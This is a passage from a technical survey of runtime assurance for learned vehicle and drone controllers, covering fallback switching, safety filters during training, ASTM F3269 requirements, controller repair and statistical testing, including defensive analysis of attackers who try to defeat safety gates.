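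The gate can use the time before the deadline to check whether the obstacle is real. If the car brakes at 2 m/s² for one second from 100 m away, it slows to 18 m/s and still has 81 m left. It needs 38 m to stop from that speed, so waiting for a second sensor has not made it less safe.

### Returning control without rapid switching

Using the same boundary to hand control to the fallback controller and to return it can cause rapid switching. Suppose the fallback controller follows a lorry at exactly the minimum distance, and the radar reading varies by up to 1 m either way. The measured margin then keeps crossing zero, and control could switch up to ten times a second.

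A separate return threshold prevents this. For example, the fallback controller could take over when the margin falls to 0 m and return control only when it reaches 5 m, so that 1 m of noise can't switch control back and forth by itself. The fallback controller must then aim for a margin above 5 m, or it will never return control.

A dwell time is a minimum period under fallback control, such as three seconds. It limits how often control can switch between the two controllers, even if the learned controller closes the gap again each time it regains control. The delay should apply only to returning control to the learned controller, because a new danger may require the fallback controller at once. A designer can also keep the fallback controller active for the rest of the trip after, say, three takeovers in a minute.

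An attacker could also exploit these measures. A half-second false alarm keeps the car under fallback control for the full dwell time, and triggering one every three seconds could keep it there indefinitely. The fallback must therefore be able to take the car somewhere safe, not just hold it at walking pace in a motorway lane.

Returning control from the fallback to the learned controller can also cause a jolt. If the fallback is braking at 3 m/s² and the learned controller commands +1 m/s², an immediate switch changes the acceleration by 4 m/s² in one step. The system can avoid the jolt by phasing in the new command over a second, provided every intermediate command is safe.

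### Simulation, reachability and learning

The stopping-distance formula is a switching rule that needs almost no computation. More complicated systems may need other methods to predict when the fallback must take over. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) compares three methods. The first simulates a few possible futures under the untrusted controller. The second, reachability, calculates a region that contains every possible future state. The third uses a neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, to choose between the untrusted controller and the fallback.

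A common rule is to let the untrusted controller continue until it is predicted to reach an unsafe state. Miller and colleagues show that this can fail even with a perfect prediction, because the switch can come too late. In their example, a car travelling at 20 m/s with a one-second lookahead would switch away from the untrusted controller 20 m from an obstacle and hit it at 16 m/s. A lookahead of 2.3 s is enough to avoid the collision at that speed, but at 30 m/s the car needs 3.3 s.

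The remedy is to switch to the fallback controller before the system leaves the recoverable set. This set contains no unsafe states, and the fallback never takes the system out of it. This guarantees safety if the system starts inside the set and the model is correct, but some switches can be unnecessary. A fallback that can only brake takes control 46 m before the obstacle, even if the learned controller was about to steer safely around it.

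The researchers tested the three methods on simulated vehicles that followed a leader. For the starting conditions used to train the network, the table shows how often each method let the untrusted controller operate and the average time per decision.

| Scenario | Simulation | Reachability | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 69.8%, 0.9 ms | 12.1%, 4.9 ms | 54.3%, 3.6 ms |
| Vehicle following a curved path | 69.0%, 6.8 ms | 35.6%, 39.9 ms | 53.3%, 3.3 ms |
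| The same with an obstacle | 51.6%, 26.7 ms | 77.9%, 97.2 ms | 52.8%, 3.4 ms |
| Aircraft among buildings | 66.2%, 361 ms | 64.6%, 193 ms | 89.0%, 3.8 ms |
| Four aircraft in formation | Not reported | 53.8%, 876 ms | 46.7%, 6.2 ms |

The learned method allowed more use of the untrusted controller than reachability in three scenarios and less in the other two. It was also much faster in the complicated scenarios. An 876 ms decision would add 17.5 m to the distance a car travelling at 20 m/s needs to respond.

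With other starting conditions, simulation led to safety violations in two cruise-control tests, reachability in one, and the learned method in none. In another 100 random runs of each scenario, neither the learned method nor reachability had a violation, but 100 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%. Outside cruise control, the reachability method used the common lookahead rule instead of the safer recoverable set, so the comparison does not show how well it would have done with that set.

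Miller and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty for unsafe states makes the best switching policy safe, if any safe policy exists. For a deterministic model with n states, non-negative rewards of at most r_max and discount factor γ, the penalty is

r_max/[γⁿ(1 − γ)]

If the best achievable return with this penalty is negative, no safe policy exists. With γ = 0.995 and r_max = 1, a 400-state model needs a penalty of about 1,485. For the motorway model with 320,000 states, the penalty would have about 700 digits. The experiments calculated the penalty from the number of steps in an episode instead of the number of states. The proof also covers only the best policy, which a network may not find in training.

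### A switch that works only once

Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, studied a fallback that cannot hand control back. Their simulated six-rotor drone could turn off its motors and open a parachute. Without this system, random wind carried the drone out of its permitted airspace in about a quarter of flights.

The program that decided when to open the parachute lost 1 point if the drone left the airspace and α points for opening the parachute. With α = 0.1, and ignoring discounting, opening the parachute is worthwhile if the drone would otherwise have more than about a 10% chance of leaving the airspace. A higher α makes the program wait longer.

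The simulator had more than 250 variables, but the program used only the distances to the boundary, the drone's speed, the wind and whether the parachute was open. It combined them in a weighted sum, which is easier to verify than a neural network. In early training, the program opened the parachute in every flight, and changing the amount of random exploration did not help. The researchers concluded that the random starting weights were the likely cause, so they instead estimated starting weights from flights in which a simple rule opened the parachute at a fixed distance from the boundary.

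The learned switch consistently outperformed the distance rule, which ignores whether the drone is flying towards or away from the boundary. Lazarus and colleagues report the results as curves without giving exact rates. Their simulation also modelled the parachute's drag only in the vertical direction, whereas a 5 m/s wind could carry a real drone about 50 m sideways during a ten-second descent.

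### Limiting the risk of a whole run

The Safe-visor architecture can accept some risky commands while limiting the probability of failure over the whole run. *Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Games* (Zhong, Cao and colleagues, 2022) describes a version in which a supervisor accepts or rejects each command and a safety advisor replaces the rejected ones. The designer sets the highest acceptable probability of failure, η.

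The supervisor first checks that its simplified, finite model will remain close enough to the real system if it accepts the command. It then calculates

E = 1 − C₁C₂

and accepts the command if E ≤ η. C₁ is a lower limit on the probability of having avoided failure so far, given the risks already taken. C₂ is the probability of avoiding failure from now on if the system takes the proposed action and the advisor controls it afterwards. With η = 1%, C₁ = 0.994 and C₂ = 0.997, E is 0.9% and the command passes. If C₂ is 0.995, E is 1.1% and the supervisor rejects it. Including C₁ prevents a controller from taking the full permitted risk again at every step.

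Zhong and colleagues tested the method on a quadrotor that had to stay within half a metre of a moving ground vehicle for a minute. In 100,000 simulated runs, a controller that issued random commands always failed without protection but never failed with the Safe-visor, whose supervisor accepted about 70% of the commands.

On a real quadrotor, the supervisor accepted only 2.5% of the reinforcement learning controller's commands in one direction and 8% in the other. The controller had learned from a model that did not match the aircraft well. The quadrotor stayed within its limits, but the safety advisor supplied almost all the commands. A designer should therefore report the intervention rate as well as the number of failures.

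### Repairing the action

*MORTAR* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses a neural network to predict a robustness value, which measures how well the run will satisfy its safety rule if the controller takes the proposed action. If the predicted value is below a threshold, MORTAR adjusts the action in up to three small steps that raise the prediction. It needs only the controller's inputs and outputs.

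The researchers tested the method on five simulated robot-arm tasks. The predictions classified runs correctly 83% to 94% of the time, and the repairs added an average of 1.3 ms per step. With repairs, one controller's success rate at inserting a peg into a hole rose from 82% to 86%. At balancing a ball under a strict rule, the success rate rose from 21% to 29%. Another ball-balancing controller always succeeded without repairs, and the paper gives two conflicting results for it with repairs, 93% and 100%.

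These tests defined safety as completing the task, so they provide little evidence about preventing accidents. A repair program can also do harm. An older method tested in the same study reduced one controller's success at catching a ball from 100% to 70%. Since Wang and colleagues offer no formal guarantee, a safety-critical system should send each repaired action through a separate gate.

### Graded responses to an intrusion

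Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, combine several responses in a system called RAIL. It calculates a risk score from three warning signs, each between 0 and 1:

risk = 1 − (1 − 0.3c)(1 − 0.4p)(1 − 0.3s)

The variable c measures the mismatch between planned and actual steering, p measures how close a collision is, and s measures how unusual the lidar data are. If c = 0.2, p = 0.6 and s = 0.5, the risk is 0.39, and RAIL intervenes because this is above its threshold of 0.3. By this formula, if c or s is at its maximum and the other two variables are zero, the risk is exactly 0.3 and RAIL does not intervene.

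Above the threshold, RAIL selects a protective action, such as braking or limiting the speed, and blends it with the controller's command:

u = (1 − α)u_controller + αu_protective

Blending a controller's command of +1 m/s² with a protective command of −4 m/s² gives −2 m/s² if the protective command has weight α = 0.6. Blending avoids sudden changes, but the result may be unsafe even if one of the commands is safe. If one command steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, averaging them may send the vehicle straight into it.

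A human can override RAIL at any time. The table compares RAIL in simulated drives under attack with HAIM, an earlier system that also learns from human interventions.

| Attack | System | Reached the goal | Human took over | Crashed or left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False steering and acceleration commands | HAIM | 62% | 74% | 65% |
| | RAIL | 68% | 37% | 34% |
| False lidar obstacle | HAIM | 77% | 17% | 20% |
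| | RAIL | 80% | 3% | 11% |

RAIL needed less human help, but a third of the drives with false commands still ended badly. The attacker inserted these commands before they reached the safety layer. An attacker who could alter commands after they left that layer would bypass RAIL's protective actions.

RAIL learns which protective actions work partly from whether a human takes over soon afterwards. If an inattentive human fails to take over, RAIL could learn that a poor response was adequate.

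### What human takeover requires

A human who takes over has to notice the request, understand the situation, choose an action and carry it out. The car keeps moving throughout. At 20 m/s with braking of 5 m/s², the required distance depends on the human's response time:

- 1.5 seconds requires 70 m.
- 5 seconds requires 140 m.
- 10 seconds requires 240 m.

Asking the human when the obstacle is 46 m away is useless, because the car needs all that distance to brake automatically. If the system asks at 200 m, the human has 7.7 s before the fallback controller must act. The request should therefore start a countdown, with the fallback controller ready to take over when it ends.

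Drivers may also start to ignore requests for help that come too often. A sensor check that produces 97 false alarms an hour would interrupt the driver about every 37 seconds. The system should handle most alarms itself. When it does need help, it should tell the driver what is wrong, since a message such as "Radar and camera disagree about an obstacle ahead" is more useful than a warning tone.

A human helps most when they have an independent source of information. A driver looking through the windscreen can see that a reported obstacle does not exist, but a remote operator watching a manipulated camera feed may be fooled along with the controller.

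ASTM allows a human to serve as the fallback, but in its ground-collision avoidance example the pilot is the untrusted controller, because a pilot may be disoriented or unconscious. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a safer arrangement for a learning autopilot, in which an automatic fallback acts first and the pilot is a second backup.

### When no allowed action remains

The gate must output a command even if every action breaks a rule. What it should do depends on why no action is left:

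- If the state estimate is too uncertain, the system can take the least risky action while it collects more data.
- If two rules conflict, it should follow an order of priority that the designer fixed in advance.
- If the danger is physically unavoidable, it should reduce the harm.

For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s cannot stop in time if it is 35 m from the obstacle when the system switches to the fallback. Full braking after the 0.3 s delay still reduces the impact speed to about 10.5 m/s, which removes 72% of the car's kinetic energy. The fallback should therefore brake even though it cannot satisfy the rule.

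In every case, the system should record the event as a gate failure and should not automatically return control once the immediate danger has passed.

### What ASTM F3269 asks for

The current edition, F3269-21, appeared in November 2021, and ASTM lists it as active. The committee wrote it for unmanned aircraft, but it may also apply to crewed ones. It marks mandatory requirements with "shall" and recommendations with "should".

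The designer must work out the conditions in which the safety system can protect the aircraft. At least one monitor must be able to detect the problem, and at least one fallback must be able to deal with it. If the monitors work up to 40 m/s but the fallbacks only up to 30 m/s, the aircraft may use the system only up to 30 m/s.

The designer must account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, and prevent harmful jolts when control switches between controllers. The system must detect failures of its own components. Each fallback may use only validated data and must have a command ready when the monitor selects it. If several fallbacks are available, the monitor needs a priority scheme, such as choosing the one with the lowest risk.

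The standard recommends, but does not require, preventing rapid switching and setting the switching boundary to achieve an acceptable false-alarm rate. It does not prescribe a dwell time, a human response time or a particular switching algorithm.

The trusted components must meet the assurance level required by the aircraft's safety assessment. Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped revise the standard and wrote before the final edition appeared, explain that the untrusted function would otherwise have needed this level. If an autopilot is critical enough to require the strictest level, its monitor, switch and fallback must meet that level instead. The developer can then update the learned autopilot with less recertification, but according to the standard, runtime assurance should not be used to make up for a poorly designed controller.

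## Training the controller with the gate in place

Designers can add a gate after training or train the controller with the gate in place. The choice affects which situations the controller encounters during training, which actions it learns to propose, and how it behaves without the gate.

| Training | What the learner experiences | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Without the gate, which designers add at deployment | The full consequences of its actions, including crashes | The gate interrupts behaviour that worked well in training |
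| With the gate throughout | Only outcomes that the gate permits | The controller may come to depend on the gate |
| With the gate at first, then with a looser gate or none | Protected experience, then states closer to danger | The controller has little experience of those states |

*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) compared the first two choices and also tested what happens when the filter is removed. A simulated drone had to fly a figure-eight that extended slightly beyond the permitted area. The highest possible return was 250.

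| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| No filter, best penalty for violations | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| Filter, correction penalty of weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction penalty of weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |

Adding the filter only at deployment reduced the first controller's return by about 10%. Training with the filter gave the best filtered performance, but it beat the best controller trained without the filter by only about 2%. The larger benefit was that it almost eliminated violations during training. However, with a penalty weight of 1, the controller came to depend on the filter and was nearly useless without it. A weight of 10 preserved the controller's return when the filter was off, although every controller in the study still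 broke some limits without the filter.

### Which action gets the credit

Suppose the car is so close to the vehicle ahead that the gate allows only braking, which earns a reward of 0.4. The controller wrongly estimates that accelerating would earn 0.9. It proposes "accelerate", the gate executes "brake", and the controller receives 0.4. The table shows what the controller learns after many such steps, assuming that it sometimes proposes braking too and that later rewards don't matter.

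| What the learner records | Estimate for accelerating | Estimate for braking | What it then proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward against the proposed action | 0.4 | 0.4 | Either |
| The reward against the executed action | 0.9 | 0.4 | Accelerate |
| The reward against the proposed action, minus 0.1 for each intervention | 0.3 | 0.4 | Brake |

Recording the proposed action correctly describes a world that contains the gate, where proposing to brake and proposing to accelerate have the same result. Without the penalty, the controller therefore has no reason to prefer braking. Recording the executed action gives a correct estimate for braking but never corrects the estimate for accelerating, because the car never accelerates in that state.

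Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the executed action, but this does not suit every algorithm. On-policy algorithms, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), learn from actions that the current controller chose, and the controller did not choose the gate's braking. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore say that these algorithms must record the proposed action. Off-policy algorithms, such as soft actor-critic (SAC), can also learn from actions that another program chose, so they can record either action.

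Recording the executed action keeps old experience accurate if the designer later loosens the gate. Suppose the controller proposed accelerating, the gate made the car brake instead, and the reward was 0.4. A record that braking earned 0.4 stays correct, but a record that proposing acceleration earned 0.4 becomes wrong once the gate lets the car accelerate. A learner that reuses old experience should therefore store both actions.

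With continuous commands, the tie extends over a whole range of proposals. In the earlier barrier example, the filter changed +1 m/s² to −1.67 m/s². It would change −1 or +3 m/s² to the same value, so all three proposals earn the same reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. The learner usually improves by following the slope of its estimated return, but an accurate estimate is flat across this range, so it doesn't indicate whether to brake more or less.

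A common remedy is a penalty that grows with the correction:

penalty = w‖u_proposed − u_executed‖²

With w = 0.1, the penalty is 0.71 for a proposed acceleration of +1 m/s² and 0.04 for −1 m/s², which steers the learner towards braking. A fixed penalty would be the same for both and leave the estimate flat between them. But the penalty also changes what the controller optimises. In the drone study, raising the penalty weight from 1 to 100 lowered the filtered return from 214.1 to 202.4.

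Another design treats the filter as the last layer of the controller and calculates how the executed command changes with the proposed one. The problem remains, because a small change to a proposed command of +1 m/s² still leaves the executed command at −1.67 m/s². Markgraf and colleagues prove that both designs have the same best achievable return. In their experiments, aliasing did more harm when the filter was part of the controller, but with suitable penalties this design could match or outperform the other.

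### Action masking

Action masking avoids the credit problem by removing forbidden actions before the controller chooses, so the proposed and executed actions are always the same. It is the training counterpart of a pre-shield. Suppose the controller gives accelerating a probability of 0.6, holding speed 0.3 and braking 0.1, and the gate forbids accelerating. The mask sets the probability of accelerating to zero and rescales the other two to 0.75 and 0.25.

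An algorithm that estimates future rewards must also apply the mask to the next state. If the mask blocks accelerating in that state, which has an estimated value of 0.9, and the best permitted action has a value of 0.4, using 0.9 would overestimate what the car can achieve.

Masking can also hide a bad preference. Because the controller never tries the forbidden action, it doesn't learn to avoid it, and removing the mask can restore the original 0.6.

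### When convergence results carry over

Let φ(s, a) be the action that the gate executes when the controller proposes a in state s. The learner then faces an MDP with

P_φ(s, a, s′) = P(s, φ(s, a), s′) and r_φ(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a))

If the gate never changes, this is an ordinary MDP, so an algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges here. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that the result is also as good as the best controller that never breaks the safety rule, under these main conditions:

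- The gate always keeps the system in the largest possible safe set and never changes a safe action.
- The gate, the environment and the reward function stay the same over time, and rewards are bounded.
- Every episode starts in the safe set.
- The controller uses the same gate after training.

Such a gate preserves optimality among safe controllers. It leaves every safe controller's actions unchanged, so the best safe controller is still available to the learner. No gated controller can do better, because everything the gate executes is safe.

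A fixed gate that is too cautious still allows convergence, but only to the best behaviour it permits. If a gate with memory must keep a fallback in charge for three seconds, the same proposal in the same physical state can have different results depending on the time remaining. The learner's state then has to include that time. Könighofer and colleagues describe shields that loosen as the controller becomes more proficient, but each change creates a new MDP, so the convergence result applies only once the changes stop.

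Few large systems have a perfect gate. *FAITH* (2026) uses a learned filter and notes that its version of the theorem therefore gives no guarantee for the deployed controller. The theorem also does not require the controller's proposals to be safe, so a controller can be optimal with the gate in place and still propose, at every step, an action that would cause a crash.

### How far controllers came to depend on the gate

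Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 controllers to measure this dependence. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The researchers used PPO and SAC, with ten random seeds per configuration, and tested each trained controller 100 times with the gate and 100 times without it.

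They compared four gates. "Simplex" gates switch to a backup controller, while "minimal-correction" gates change the command as little as possible. Each type had an explicit version, which uses a safe set defined in advance, and an implicit version, which simulates the backup controller to check whether it could still keep the system safe. The table gives average results for PPO on two-dimensional docking, where the spacecraft had to obey a speed limit that fell as it approached.

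| Gate during training | Penalty for interventions | Docked with gate | Docked without gate | Steps over a speed limit without gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit simplex | No | 85% | 83% | 155 |
| Explicit simplex | Yes | 88% | 89% | 1 |
| Implicit simplex | No | 92% | 34% | 148 |
| Implicit simplex | Yes | 73% | 46% | 148 |
| Explicit minimal-correction | No | 96% | 23% | 127 |
| Explicit minimal-correction | Yes | 93% | 80% | 153 |
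| Implicit minimal-correction | No | 96% | 19% | 115 |
| Implicit minimal-correction | Yes | 95% | 77% | 156 |

The controllers in the first row could dock without the gate, but they were speeding for about two thirds of each run. Checking only whether the spacecraft docked would therefore miss their dependence on the gate. Only the explicit simplex gate with a penalty produced controllers that both docked and kept to the limits. Controllers trained with a penalty for violations but no gate docked in 68% to 93% of runs when tested without one, and exceeded a limit on about one step per run.

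The small intervention penalty may explain part of this difference. Each intervention subtracted 0.001 from the reward, while docking added 1, so 200 interventions subtracted only 0.2. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of larger penalties to future work. The later drone results suggest that this effect can be large, since raising the penalty weight from 1 to 10 removed the loss of return.

Recording the executed action worked badly with PPO, as expected for an on-policy algorithm. These controllers almost never docked, with or without the gate. On the pendulum, it lowered the return with the gate from 988 to 851, and the return without the gate was only 307. The other PPO controllers did not depend on the gate in the pendulum task, where staying upright is both safe and well rewarded. SAC rarely learned to dock, partly because the researchers had designed the reward for PPO.

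In three-dimensional docking, the implicit minimal-correction gate intervened at essentially every step, and controllers that docked in 80% of runs without it docked in only 3% with it. Testing a gate with a controller known to behave well would reveal a fault like this in the gate before training begins.

*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) separated the effects of the filter and the penalty. Its simulated robot had to reach a goal among obstacles in 1,000 random test environments.

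| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Neither filter nor penalty | Not reported | 51.4% |
| Penalty only | Not reported | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

When deployed without the filter, a controller trained with only the filter did worse than one trained with neither the filter nor the penalty. The penalty accounted for nearly all of the controller's ability to operate without the filter. Yang and colleagues also trained a humanoid robot with both, and it avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without the filter. In the simulation, removing the filter still raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%.

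The learned controller's dependence on the gate is acceptable if the gate always runs, but it makes a gate failure more dangerous. If an attacker can disable the gate, the fallback controller should take over rather than the learned one. Designers should test the learned controller in simulation with the gate off, and count violations as well as completed tasks.

### When a gate speeds up learning

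By preventing crashes, a gate can help a controller learn in fewer steps. In the drone study, controllers that trained with the filter and started only from safe states passed a return of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps than with standard training. Each simulated step took about five times as long to compute with the full method, so total computing time could still have roughly doubled. On a real drone, a step lasts equally long with either method, so needing fewer steps shortens training.

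Oh and colleagues found that how much a safety filter helps learning depends on where the hazards are. In one task, a simulated car earned reward for driving fast around a circle inside a square wall. A filter that simulated a stop before approving each action prevented every violation, and the car learned faster and earned more reward than without it. In a second task, the car had to reach a goal among pillars. The filter again prevented every violation but barely changed the learning speed, probably because a direct path to the goal was often safe.

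Both tasks used SAC, which gained little from gates in the docking study, so the choice of algorithm alone does not determine whether a gate helps. A gate is most likely to help when unsafe trials are common and it allows most useful actions. It can slow learning when it blocks large regions or makes many proposed actions look alike. Könighofer and colleagues add that experience of unsafe states can help a controller generalise.

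The type of gate also affects training. In docking, controllers trained with minimal-correction gates succeeded earlier, while those trained with simplex gates reached high returns sooner. Hamilton and colleagues attribute this to simplex gates intervening only at the last moment, which gives the learner more varied experience.

Interventions can become rarer as training proceeds. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a filter for a drifting car made large corrections early in training and much smaller ones later. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) keeps the same filter in training and deployment so that the controller learns strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides.

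### Repairing a controller after failed verification

Designers can also correct the finished controller. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, describe a method for this. Their program, ReachECO, works on controllers that divide the state space into finitely many cells and choose one action per cell. It proceeds as follows:

1. It calculates regions that contain every state the system could reach from the permitted starting states.
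2. If a region could lead to a violation, it searches for other actions that would keep the system safe.
3. If it finds none, it goes back one time step and searches again, because the harmful action may have come earlier.
4. It combines the changes so that each cell still has one action, preferring actions close to the original ones.
5. It repeats the verification from the earliest step affected.

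The program returns either a certified controller or "unknown". The certificate covers all future time if the calculated regions stop growing, and a fixed number of steps otherwise. Kresse and colleagues prove that the certificates are correct for their model and that the program always finishes, given finite limits on the search.

In a cruise-control task, ReachECO repaired all five controllers in an average of 19 seconds, given only a definition of a collision. It changed about 13% of the controllers' actions and raised their average reward from 2,434 to 3,861. None of the controllers retrained for another 200,000 steps was safe in every test, and some lost much of their reward.

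In a second task, a simulated car had no violations in 1,000 test runs, but verification found a possible one after three steps. ReachECO removed it in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells. The violation may have been a rare real failure, or it may have been a false alarm caused by the calculated regions being larger than the true ones.

A repair could replace a gate in a small, closed system whose controller never changes and whose model is reliable. But the motorway car's cruise-control certificate assumes that the vehicle ahead keeps a constant speed, so it does not cover emergency braking. A false reading can also put the car in the wrong cell, where the repaired controller may choose an action that is unsafe at the true gap. If an attacker replaces the controller's software, the repair is lost too. A separate gate can allow for sensor errors and will still check the new controller's commands.

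Repair is therefore more useful for lowering the intervention rate. If engineers repair the controller against the same model and rule that the gate uses, the gate should never need to intervene in the situations the certificate covers. An intervention there would point to a wrong assumption, a bad reading or a changed controller. The main obstacle is scale. The method has so far worked only on systems with few state variables, and the computation grows quickly as searches get longer.

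## Testing gated controllers in driving

A car with a gated controller may finish a test without crashing because the controller drove well or because the gate repeatedly corrected its actions. To find out which, engineers can test the controller and the gate separately and then together, running each test under three kinds of conditions.

| | Normal driving | Random faults | Attacker who knows the gate |
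|---|---|---|---|
| Controller alone | How well does it drive? | Which faults does it tolerate? | How much harm can an attack do without a gate? |
| Gate with a simple controller | How often does the gate intervene needlessly? | Does the gate still prevent crashes? | Can false data make the gate fail? |
| Both together | How much performance does the gate cost? | Do they still complete the task safely? | How much risk remains? |

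Two simple controllers are useful for the middle row. One follows a cautious formula and never needs correcting, so any intervention indicates a fault in the gate. The other always accelerates, so only the gate can prevent a crash. A well-trained controller is a poor substitute for the second because it rarely proposes a dangerous action.

The random faults should include noisy, missing and late readings, as well as errors in the gate's model. For example, if the gate assumes that the car can brake at 6 m/s², the car should manage only 4 m/s² in some runs. All nine tests should start from the same traffic situations, so that differences in traffic do not explain differences in the results. Engineers should finalize the gate's settings before the final tests and run those tests in situations that they did not use for tuning.

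### What driving simulators leave out

Most of these tests have to take place in a simulator, because crashing thousands of real cars is impractical. The common simulators vary widely in their level of detail.

| Simulator | What it simulates | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| highway-env | Simple car movements on motorways, ramps, junctions and roundabouts; the controller usually receives a list of positions and speeds | Realistic sensors, tyres and weather |
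| SUMO | Traffic in whole road networks, with rules for following and changing lanes | Sensors and most details of each car's motion |
| MetaDrive | Randomly generated roads and recorded traffic, with vehicle physics and basic sensors | Realistic images and most sensor faults |
| CARLA | Three-dimensional towns with weather, cameras, lidar and radar | Many optical effects in real cameras, and the car's own computers and wiring |

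A simulator can reproduce attacks only on parts that it models. Highway-env cannot reproduce the light patterns that fooled stereo cameras, but a tester can add the resulting 20 m error to the distance reading by hand. CARLA's standard camera outputs a finished image, so a tester would have to add a model of the separate exposures to reproduce the pulsed-light attack on HDR cameras.

Simulators can also hide slow computation. They usually wait for the controller to choose an action before they move the cars, so a gate that takes half a second looks as good as one that takes a millisecond. On the road, a car at 20 m/s would cover 10 m in that half second. Testers therefore have to measure computation time on the car's hardware and add the delay to the simulation.

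### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Collisions per kilometre | Number of collisions divided by the distance driven |
| Safety cost per step | Steps that break the safety rule divided by all steps driven |
| Early termination | Share of runs that end in a crash or another failure before the time limit |
| Intervention rate | Steps at which the gate changes or replaces the action, divided by all steps |
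| Needless interventions | Share of interventions in which the controller's action was safe |
| Detection delay | Time from the first false reading to the first alarm |
| Task completion | Share of runs that reach the destination |
| Worst-case computation time | Longest possible time from receiving an observation to issuing the final command |

Evaluating a gated driving controller takes more than one measure, because a car that never moves has no collisions and a gate that always brakes has almost no detection delay. In the attacks on MetaDrive, the safety cost rose while the return barely changed. Tests of the RAIL system counted human takeovers as well as crashes, because takeovers, like gates, can hide a controller's mistakes.

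Total safety cost can fall when runs end early, as the attacks on DroneCircle showed. In this invented example, a run lasts at most 300 steps, and each step that breaks the following-distance rule adds 1 to the total.

| Condition | Steps driven | Total cost | Cost per step | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 300 | 3 | 0.01 | Time limit |
| Weak attack | 300 | 90 | 0.30 | Time limit |
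| Strong attack | 40 | 30 | 0.75 | Crash |

The strong attack causes a third as many violations as the weak attack in total, but two and a half times as many per step. Counting each of the 260 missing steps as a violation raises the strong attack's total to 290. For the first and last runs together, dividing all violations by all steps gives 0.10, while averaging the two rates gives 0.38, so a study should state which method it used.

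To identify needless interventions, the tester can rewind the simulation to the moment the gate intervened and let the controller's action through. The car ahead then brakes as hard as the gate's model allows, and the test car uses its fallback. If the test car stays safe, the intervention was needless. A gate that accounts for sensor errors will always make some needless interventions, because it has less information than the simulator.

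Tests that report detection delay also need to report the share of attacks that never caused an alarm. If the average delay leaves out missed attacks, a detector that catches one attack in ten within 0.1 seconds and misses the rest still has an excellent average.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose that each run has the same probability p of a crash. The probability of n independent runs without a crash is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p for which this equals 0.05:

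p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Runs | Crashes | Upper limit on the crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 2.95% |
| 100 | 1 | 4.7% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.10% |
| 30,000 | 0 | 0.01% |

A hundred runs without a crash are therefore compatible with a crash rate of about 3% per run. If each run lasts a minute, that could mean almost two crashes an hour. The same formula applies to missed deadlines. If a gate makes 10,000 independent decisions on time, its true rate of late decisions could still be as high as 0.03%, or about 11 an hour at ten decisions a second.

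Comparing two gates takes even more runs. A tester needs about 2,300 runs of each gate to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between crash rates of 1% and 2% at the usual 5% significance level. Even many runs of one trained controller reveal little about the training method, since another controller trained the same way may behave differently.

These limits apply only to the mix of situations in the test, so they do not cover an attacker who picks the situations where the system is weakest.

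Road testing alone can't establish the death rates that regulators care about. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets approval rules for driverless vehicles, gives an indicative limit of one death in 10 million hours of operation. Confirming this at 95% confidence would take 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would need about eight years to complete those hours.

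Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur. It then corrects for this with weights:

estimated crash rate = (1/n) Σ wᵢcᵢ, with wᵢ = p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here cᵢ is 1 if run i ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, p(xᵢ) is the probability of situation xᵢ on the road, and q(xᵢ) is its probability in the test. Suppose the car ahead makes an emergency stop in one trip out of 10,000, and the controller crashes in 5% of these cases. Ordinary testing would produce one such crash in 200,000 trips on average. If the tester simulates only emergency stops, 200 runs produce about ten crashes. Each has a weight of 1/10,000, so the estimate is five crashes per million trips.

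The Next Web (2026) reports that the robotaxi company Zoox uses a similar approach. Zoox uses simulations to find the conditions in which a collision is most likely, then weights the results by how often its fleet meets those conditions. The weights are only as accurate as the traffic data behind them, and the estimate omits any dangerous situation that the tester never simulates.

### An attacker who adapts to the gate

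A fixed set of attacks soon becomes too easy, because engineers adjust the defence until it stops them. An adaptive test gives the attacker the gate's design and settings and lets it search for the strongest attack on the whole system. For a car with a CUSUM detector, the attacker's problem is to

maximise E[Σ cₜ]

subject to ‖δₜ‖∞ ≤ ε and Sₜ ≤ h at every step

where cₜ is the safety cost, δₜ the change to the observation, ε the perturbation budget, Sₜ the detector's running sum and h its alarm level. A second attacker should try to cause as many needless interventions as possible, because a car that keeps stopping on a motorway is dangerous too.

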